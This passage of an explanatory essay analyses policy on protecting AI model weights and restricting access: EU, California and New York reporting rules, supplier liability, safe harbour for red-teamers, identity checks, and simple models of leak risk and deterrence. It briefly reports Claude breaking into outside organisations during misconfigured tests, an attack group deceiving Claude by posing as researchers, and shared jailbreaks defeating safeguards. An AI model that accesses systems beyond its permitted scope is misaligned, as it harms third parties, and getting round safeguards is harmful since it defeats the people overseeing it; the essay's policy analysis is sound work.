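A signatory may replace a measure with another that achieves the same purpose. It must plan for outside attackers like those at RAND's third security level. The measure on background checks doesn't mention customers' staff, though an employee of a customer leaked Mistral's model. A model needs none of this protection if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This exemption is sensible in general, but a model that is weaker overall may still be better at something dangerous.

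### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework describing, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from "internal or external parties", according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). Unlike the EU's code, the law does not list particular measures. It holds developers to their own commitments, so a company that promises little has less risk of a penalty. A company that promises background checks and then skips them can face a penalty of up to $1 million.

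New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same thresholds. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets penalties for large developers of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but does not let private individuals sue under it. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that the state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. A similar Illinois law, which adds independent audits, also takes effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. As of December 2026, the EU's and California's duties apply, but New York's and Illinois's do not yet.

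California and New York both require developers to report "critical safety incidents", but theft of weights or unauthorised access to them counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". New York's original law, which the governor signed in December 2025, also counted theft, accidental release and unauthorised access if they showed an increased risk of critical harm, according to the National Law Review. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* explains that an amendment signed on 27 March 2026 brought the definitions closer to California's.

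Using one definition in both states saves developers work and spares officials some trivial reports. But the original rule was better suited to stolen weights, because a state that hears of a theft within three days can warn likely victims and help look for the thief. If it hears only after someone is hurt, the copy may already have spread widely.

### Weights copied on a Monday

Suppose that on Monday 4 January 2027 a developer discovers that an engineer has copied a leading model's weights to a personal drive. Nobody has been hurt yet. On 11 January, the developer learns that a buyer used the copy in an attack that seriously injured someone. The developer has signed the EU code, and all three sets of rules apply to the model.

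| Rules | Who must hear | Deadline after the copying | Deadline after the injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | The EU's AI Office | Saturday 9 January | Tuesday 26 January |
| California | Office of Emergency Services | None | Tuesday 26 January |
| New York | Office within the Department of Financial Services | None | Thursday 14 January |

The Saturday deadline is open to dispute. The code's five-day limit applies when the "involvement" of a model led to a serious cybersecurity breach, and in this case the model was only copied. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* says the code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents unclear. However, the code lists the exfiltration of weights as an example of such a breach, and its definition of exfiltration includes transfer by an unauthorised person, so a cautious developer would report. The developer must then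 send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

New York's 72 hours begin when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it can't wait for its investigation to finish, as National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* points out. Both states also give a developer 24 hours to warn the police or another suitable authority when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Read literally, though, neither law would require this warning if the engineer threatened on 5 January to sell the weights to a terrorist, because the theft would not yet have injured anyone and so would not be a critical safety incident.

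Other reporting deadlines may fall sooner. EU data-protection law allows 72 hours to report a breach of personal data, which would make the deadline Thursday 7 January. European regulators said in 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, so the theft of its weights might count as such a breach. A company listed in the United States must also tell investors within four business days of deciding that a cybersecurity incident is material.

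### Employers and their suppliers

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an employer remains responsible for its customers' data when staff ignore its rules. If an employee pastes a patient's complaint into an unapproved chatbot, the employer may have to notify the regulator and, if the risk is high, the patient. The regulator can fine the employer for inadequate security, up to €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A written ban that everyone ignores would be weak evidence that the employer's security was adequate.

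Employers may face more legal risk from well-meaning staff than from malicious ones. An employee of Morrisons, a British supermarket chain, posted the payroll details of nearly 100,000 colleagues online. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court ruled that Morrisons was not liable, because the employee was pursuing a grudge against the company and not doing his job. Someone who uses a forbidden chatbot to finish a report on time is doing their job, so their employer could not easily use that defence.

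Contracts largely decide who pays when a supplier causes a leak. Suppose a testing company's contract limits its liability to $500,000, and a leak through its worker's shared login costs the developer $20 million. The developer bears $19.5 million of the loss, so it has good reason to check the supplier's security beforehand. Such limits don't bind outsiders. The organisations that Claude broke into during misconfigured tests could try to sue both Anthropic and Irregular for negligence, and the two companies would then have to dispute which of them was responsible for the misunderstanding.

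### Protection for people who test safeguards

Researchers who test safeguards have to try to get round them, which many providers' terms forbid. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to sue or ban people who do this in good faith. Without such a promise, researchers may avoid the tests most likely to embarrass a developer.

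American law only partly protects researchers who break restrictions to test AI systems. The Justice Department's 2022 policy tells federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but it doesn't stop a company from suing. The policy also covers only research into security flaws, and a chatbot's racist advice may not count as one. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office refused to exempt AI researchers from the ban on breaking digital locks. It reasoned that their main difficulty came from providers' control over accounts, which an exemption would not change.

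Developers can object that attackers also claim to be researchers, as the GTG-1002 group did when it deceived Claude. Approving testers in advance would exclude most impostors, but it would let developers choose friendly testers. It would be better to judge testers on whether they avoided harm, took no more data than they needed, and told the developer before publishing. Portugal adopted a similar protection for security researchers in December 2025. Impostors gain little from such a rule, because it only affects whether testers are punished afterwards, and models can still refuse their requests.

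### Should every customer have to prove their identity?

Banks must verify their customers' identities, and some people want the same rule for AI providers. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies do this for their foreign customers. China already requires services that generate synthetic media to verify users' identities before letting them publish.

Supporters of a legal duty to identify customers want investigators to be able to trace requests to a person if a model helps plan an attack. They say the duty would also make bans harder to evade and stop careful providers from losing customers to rivals that don't check identity.

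But people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and politics, and a verified account attaches a name to those conversations. A thief or a hostile government could then obtain both. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity, so requiring every user to verify their identity would exclude many of the people with the fewest other sources of advice. The name may also be the wrong person's, if a reseller paid somebody else to pass the check.

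Being able to trace users is most useful where a single user could do great damage, and few people in those cases have a strong claim to anonymity. A law could therefore require identity checks for access to advanced hacking tools and for customers who send millions of requests, but not for ordinary chat. Resellers could still try to stay below the request limit by using many small accounts.

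## Why can leakage not be brought to zero, and what is partial prevention worth?

Some access will leak even if a developer vets its staff, watches its logs and checks its customers' identities. The developer has to trust many people, one of them is often enough to break a restriction, and nobody can recall a file once strangers have copied it. A restriction that keeps most people out, or keeps everyone out for six months, can still prevent a lot of harm. How much it prevents depends largely on whether the harm grows with each additional user or one user is enough to cause it.

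### The chance that somebody leaks

Suppose each person with access to a secret has the same probability, p, of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that one person keeps the secret is 1 − p. The chance that all n people keep it is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose a person has a 0.001 chance of leaking a secret in any given year. That person would have a 96 per cent chance of keeping it for 40 years. A group of such people would be much less likely to keep it that long.

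| People with access | Chance of a leak within one year | Chance of a leak within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.9% | 22% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 99% |

The chance of a leak is zero only if nobody has access, or if nobody with access could ever make a mistake, bear a grudge or take a bribe. Halving the number of people with access nearly halves the risk in a small group, but reduces it by less in a large one. If each person has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking in a given year, cutting the group from 1,000 people to 500 lowers the yearly chance of a leak from 63 to 39 per cent. To get the risk for 1,000 people below 5 per cent, each person's chance would have to fall to about one in 20,000, and no employer could observe enough people for long enough to confirm that it had.

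### Why people don't leak independently

Vetting can help because some people are more likely to leak than others. Suppose that 990 of the 1,000 have a p of 0.0005, while the other ten, perhaps because of debts or a grudge, have a p of 0.05. The chance of a leak in a year is still about 64 per cent. Vetting that finds and excludes five of the ten lowers it to 53 per cent. The developer would have to exclude about 250 people at random to achieve the same reduction.

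Vetting can also link people's risks. If a screening company never looks for undeclared foreign businesses, the people it passes may share that weakness, and a foreign recruiter who notices can target it. Deterrence links their risks too. A well-publicised conviction such as Linwei Ding's probably makes many engineers more careful at once, and seeing a colleague leak without consequences may make many less careful.

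A shared culture matters most when an outsider is looking for a leaker. Suppose a foreign agency approaches engineers one after another, and each has a 1 per cent chance of accepting. If the others ignore the offer, the agency has a 63 per cent chance of finding a willing engineer within 100 approaches. Suppose each engineer also has a 20 per cent chance of reporting the approach, which would end the attempt. The agency's chance of success is then just under 5 per cent, however many engineers the company employs. This adds to the case against treating foreign-born staff as suspects.

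Anger can also spread through a company. Suppose nobody leaks in nine years out of ten, but in the tenth a bitter dispute raises everyone's p to 0.01. The average p is still 0.001, but the chance of a leak among 1,000 people in a randomly chosen year is 10 per cent, compared with 63 per cent if they acted independently. During the dispute, a leak is almost certain. Managers usually know when they are about to announce mass dismissals or an unpopular military contract, so they could reduce access beforehand.

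### How long do large groups keep secrets?

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate p from real cases in order to show that a conspiracy as large as a faked moon landing would have come out long ago. He took three secrets that insiders had exposed, assumed that each had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, and calculated the lowest p consistent with that assumption. The last column of the table shows what the simple formula gives for a group of 1,000 using his estimates.

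| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Lowest yearly p | Chance of a leak in a year among 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4 in a million | 0.4% |
| The Tuskegee study, which left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4 in a million | 0.4% |
| Unsound forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million | 22% |

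Using the lowest estimate, Grimes calculated that about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years, or about 1,250 for ten, with at most a 5 per cent risk of exposure.

Unlike the simple formula, his treats 1 − (1 − p)^n as a steady rate of exposure per year and calculates the chance of exposure after t years as 1 − e^(−t × rate). The two give nearly the same results for small groups, but his predicts slower exposure for very large ones because the rate can never exceed one per year. By his formula, a moon-landing hoax involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak would reach a 95 per cent chance of exposure after 3.7 years, compared with 1.8 years by the simple formula.

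The estimates of p have bigger problems. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objects that the figure of 30,000 for PRISM is the agency's whole workforce, including janitors. If only 300 people knew, p would be 100 times higher. Grimes deliberately chose large numbers, which lower p, to be generous to the people keeping the secret. But Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that Grimes could study only secrets that came out. Leaving out the secrets that people have kept has the opposite effect, making p look too high by an amount nobody can measure.

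Robbins also found a mathematical error in how the model treats groups that shrink as members die. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed the equations and left the conclusions unchanged, and Robbins agrees that the error hardly affects them. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) reuses essentially the same lowest estimate of p, so it adds no new evidence about how well people keep secrets.

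Hagen reports another objection from the philosopher M Dentith, who says that the people who exposed these secrets were not conspirators. Hagen answers that they did work for the institutions concerned. The objection matters even less for an AI developer, because an employee who comes across the weights and copies them is as much of a problem as one whose job is to guard them.

Model weights also differ from the secrets Grimes studied. Someone who reveals a secret must be believed for the leak to matter, and Hagen describes apparent confessions to political murders that persuaded few officials. With a leaked model, anyone with suitable computers can run it and see that it works. But a developer can limit the ability to copy the weights to very few employees, whereas everyone who knows a secret can reveal it.

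The formula is therefore more useful for comparing policies than for predicting leaks. A developer can use it to see that doubling a small group of holders will nearly double the risk, but not whether that risk is nearer to 0.4 or 22 per cent a year.

### One well-meaning person is enough

Some people leak because they think it will make the world better. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why this happens too often even when everyone means well.

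Suppose that several researchers each hold a copy of a model's weights and would publish it only if they thought this would do more good than harm. Publication would in fact do harm, with a value of −1 on some scale. Each researcher's estimate of that value may be too high or too low, and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each researcher then has about a 16 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that publication would do good. The chance that at least one publishes is 58 per cent with five researchers and 82 per cent with ten.

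The average of the researchers' estimates would probably be close to the truth, but the most optimistic researcher decides for everybody. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia for hunting in 1859. Many others could have done so and had not. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) mentions the team that synthesised horsepox, a relative of smallpox, and published its genome. Other researchers might have refrained for fear of misuse, but one team was enough to make the information public.

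The leak formula applies here too, but to honest mistakes rather than misconduct, so vetting people for debts or disloyalty doesn't help. Requiring more people to agree helps more. If publication requires the agreement of any two of the five researchers, the chance of publication falls from 58 to 18 per cent, assuming that two who favour it can find each other. If it requires a majority, the chance falls to 3 per cent.

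Without such a rule, people can still hold back on their own. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an essay replying to the paper, argues that sensible people would do this anyway. A researcher's decision to publish makes a difference only if nobody else publishes. In that case the others must all think it a bad idea, which gives her a reason to doubt her own judgement. Bostrom and colleagues make the same point and calculate how cautious people should be if good and bad ideas are equally common and errors in judging them are as large as the differences between ideas. If only one person is able to act, she should do so on any estimate above zero, but if four people are able to, each should wait for an estimate above 1. They doubt that most people can reason this way, and one person who doesn't is enough to cause a leak.

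People disagree about whether the world would be better if fewer people acted alone. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who gave newspapers the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most of Ellsberg's colleagues with the same clearance would presumably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends people who act alone and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede the historical record is unclear. Bostrom and colleagues say we may remember the successes better than the failures. They also suggest that a vote could include the people affected as well as those able to act, which might have favoured Ellsberg.

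When a group decides not to publish a model's weights, a member who disagrees has a reason to defer, because the group can still publish them later if it was wrong, but nobody can undo a release.

The same reasoning applies to vetoes. If any one of five reviewers can reject a security researcher's application for access, the most pessimistic reviewer decides, and the developer will turn away too many good applicants.

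### Copies that nobody can recall

In *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002), Biddle, England and two colleagues at Microsoft studied what happens to digital files after they leak. They used "darknet" to mean all the ways people share files without permission, from internet networks to discs passed between friends. They assumed that some buyers of any widely sold song or film will manage to copy it, that people copy what interests them, and that fast connections link these people. One expert who removes the copy protection therefore defeats it for everyone, because the others can download the unprotected file.

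Biddle and colleagues left military and industrial secrets out of their argument because few people hold them. The weights of a closed model are this kind of secret while they stay on guarded servers, and no developer has confirmed the theft of a leading model's weights. Once weights leak, the rest of the argument applies, as Meta discovered with LLaMA. The argument applies to jailbreaks from the start because so many people have accounts.

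The value of protection also depends on how quickly and widely copies spread. Biddle and colleagues reason that even sophisticated protection would be useless if a copy reached everyone instantly, but weak protection would work well if people shared only within small, isolated groups. A leaked model of several terabytes probably falls in between, because it takes much longer to download than a song and few people own a machine that can run it.

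"The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution" predicted that lawsuits would not end file sharing, because people could still share files within groups of friends. It therefore advised sellers to compete on convenience and low prices. Stronger protection could even reduce sales, because it makes the legal file less useful than the pirated one.

Lawful streaming services later offered much of that convenience, and figures from the EU's intellectual property office, EUIPO, give the advice some support. The average person's use of pirate sources in the EU fell by 15.1 per cent between 2017 and 2018, according to INPI's *EUIPO report on Online copyright infringement in the EU* (2019). Use fell by 32 per cent for music, 19.2 per cent for films and 7.7 per cent for television. The difference could be because one subscription covers most of the music people want to hear, while television viewers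 may need several. Wolters Kluwer's *EUIPO publishes report on Online Copyright Infringement in the European Union* reports that the decline continued to the end of 2020, apart from a temporary rise in film piracy that spring. TorrentFreak's *EU Research Links Youth Unemployment and Income Inequality to More Piracy* reports that people also pirate less where incomes are higher and where more people know about legal services.

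After this decline, EUIPO's *Online Copyright Infringement in the European Union* (2023) found piracy rising again, mainly in television and publications. By 2023 it had levelled off at about 10.2 visits to pirate sources per internet user per month, half of them for television, according to *Trends in Digital Copyright Infringement in the European Union* (2024). The 2018 figure was 9.7, but the two are not directly comparable because the later count also includes publications and software.

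Biddle and colleagues were therefore right that piracy would survive and that a good legal service would draw people away from it. They were less accurate about the form piracy would take, because they considered central websites easy targets for lawyers, yet Europeans still visit pirate websites in large numbers. It is unknown whether sharing among friends has also grown. EUIPO tracks visits to websites, as Bornas Cayuela (2026) explains in *Online Copyright Infringement in the European Union*, and this method would miss files that friends exchange privately.

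Legal access to AI can reduce leakage wherever the use itself is acceptable. An employer can provide a good chatbot, and a provider can sell to a country it used to block. This doesn't work for uses that nobody should be allowed. A developer can't offer a lawful version of help with a biological weapon the way a record company can sell a song to someone who would otherwise pirate it.

### Whom does a restriction deter?

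People get round a restriction when they expect the gain to outweigh the money, time and risk involved. Suppose that 1,000 people want something a model refuses to provide. It is worth $10 to each of 900 casual users, $100 to each of 90 keen ones, and $10,000 to each of ten determined ones. The table shows what happens as the cost of getting round the restriction rises.

| Cost of getting round it | People who still do | Harm prevented if all 1,000 would do equal harm | Harm prevented if only the ten determined users would do harm |
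|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 0% | 0% |
| $20 | 100 | 90% | 0% |
| $200 | 10 | 99% | 0% |
| $2,000 | 10 | 99% | 0% |

A small obstacle stops most users because most don't want the restricted output very much. It is useful against harassment and fake sexual images, where each person who gives up may mean one fewer victim. The price increase from $200 to $2,000 stops nobody, and honest customers may face more checks.

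Even when only determined users are dangerous, deterring the others can help indirectly, because an investigator will read ten suspicious accounts more carefully than 1,000. Real people also don't divide as neatly as they do in the table. Someone who wants to hurt a former partner may be angry for only an evening and give up after two refusals.

However, a restriction becomes easier to get round once someone shares a method. The first person to find one may spend weeks on it, then post it for free or sell it for a few dollars. The obstacle that stopped 990 people now stops hardly any. Resellers in China have gone further, selling blocked access to Claude for less than legal access costs.

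Biddle and colleagues call a protection weak if breaking it once breaks it everywhere, and strong if a method that breaks one copy doesn't work on another. By this standard, a safeguard is weak if the same published jailbreak defeats it for every user, at least until the developer blocks that jailbreak. An identity check is stronger, because each new account needs another person or another convincing forgery. A developer that wants to deter casual users should therefore prefer obstacles that each user has to overcome separately.

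Watermarks also discourage leaks, mainly by making people afraid of being traced. However, Biddle and colleagues warned that someone with several differently marked copies can average them to damage the marks. If a developer gives ten customers marked copies of a model, the marks would therefore deter a single careless employee better than they would deter two customers who cooperate.

### Harms that need only one breach

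A fraudster who gets past a safeguard may rob a few people, and ten fraudsters will rob about ten times as many. But if an attack could start an epidemic, a single success is a disaster. In the table, each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, a figure invented for illustration, and each row has a tenth as many attempts as the row above.

| Attempts in a year | Expected successes | Chance of at least one success |
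|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 9.5% |

For fraud, cutting the attempts from 10,000 to 1,000 prevents nine successes out of ten, and the next cut prevents less than one more. For the epidemic, the first cut still leaves a 63 per cent chance of disaster, and the second does more good than the first. Partial prevention of this kind of harm may therefore look disappointing until it is nearly complete.

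The people who persist are probably also the most capable. If each of the remaining 100 attempts has a one in 100 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is again 63 per cent, and the restriction has mostly removed people who would have failed anyway. A developer should therefore judge a safeguard against biological misuse by whether it stops skilled people, rather than by the share of attempts it blocks.

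A single leak of a model's weights is enough to put the model out of the developer's control, but the damage afterwards may grow with the number of people who run it. Removing copies from popular websites won't restore that control, though it may keep the model from people who wouldn't search for long.

### What six months are worth

Hagen credits the philosopher David Coady with observing that a secret often needs to last only until it has served its purpose. A restriction that breaks after six months may likewise have served its purpose if defenders used that time.

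Suppose a new model can find 1,000 dangerous flaws in widely used software. Defenders get it at once and repair a fixed share of the remaining flaws each month. If the restriction on attackers' access never holds, they get the model the same day and can choose among all 1,000 flaws. If it holds for six months, they find only the flaws that defenders have not yet repaired.

| Share of remaining flaws repaired each month | Flaws left after six months |
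|---|---|
| 20% | 262 |
| 10% | 531 |
| 2% | 886 |
| None | 1,000 |

If defenders repair 20 per cent of the remaining flaws each month, a six-month delay removes nearly three quarters of the attackers' opportunities. Another six months would remove 193 more flaws, compared with 738 in the first six, so the burden on honest users may soon outweigh the benefit of a longer restriction. The restriction also becomes pointless once an open-weight model can find the same flaws. If nobody repairs the flaws, the delay postpones the attacks by six months without reducing the damage.

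Delay therefore helps most when people can prepare for the harm, for example by repairing software or stockpiling vaccines. It helps less with harms the victim can't prepare for, such as a fake sexual image of her, although nobody can use the tool against her until it becomes available.

A restriction that leaks unnoticed can be worse than its designers think, because defenders who believe they have six months may repair the easiest flaws first and leave the most dangerous for later. If they learn of a leak on the first day, they can repair the most dangerous flaws first. This is a good reason for developers to tell their partners about suspected leaks quickly, even before knowing how serious they are.

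The same method can compare a short list of approved defenders with a long one. Suppose that 50 organisations repair 5 per cent of the remaining flaws each month and 200 organisations repair 20 per cent. Suppose also that each organisation has a 0.3 per cent chance of leaking the model during the six months, and that any leak happens on the first day, the worst case. With 50 organisations, the chance of a leak is 14 per cent, and the expected number of flaws still open when attackers get the model is about 772. With 200, the chance rises to 45 per cent, but the expected number falls to about 595. A developer that cared only about avoiding a leak would choose the shorter list, even though it leaves the public exposed to more flaws on average.
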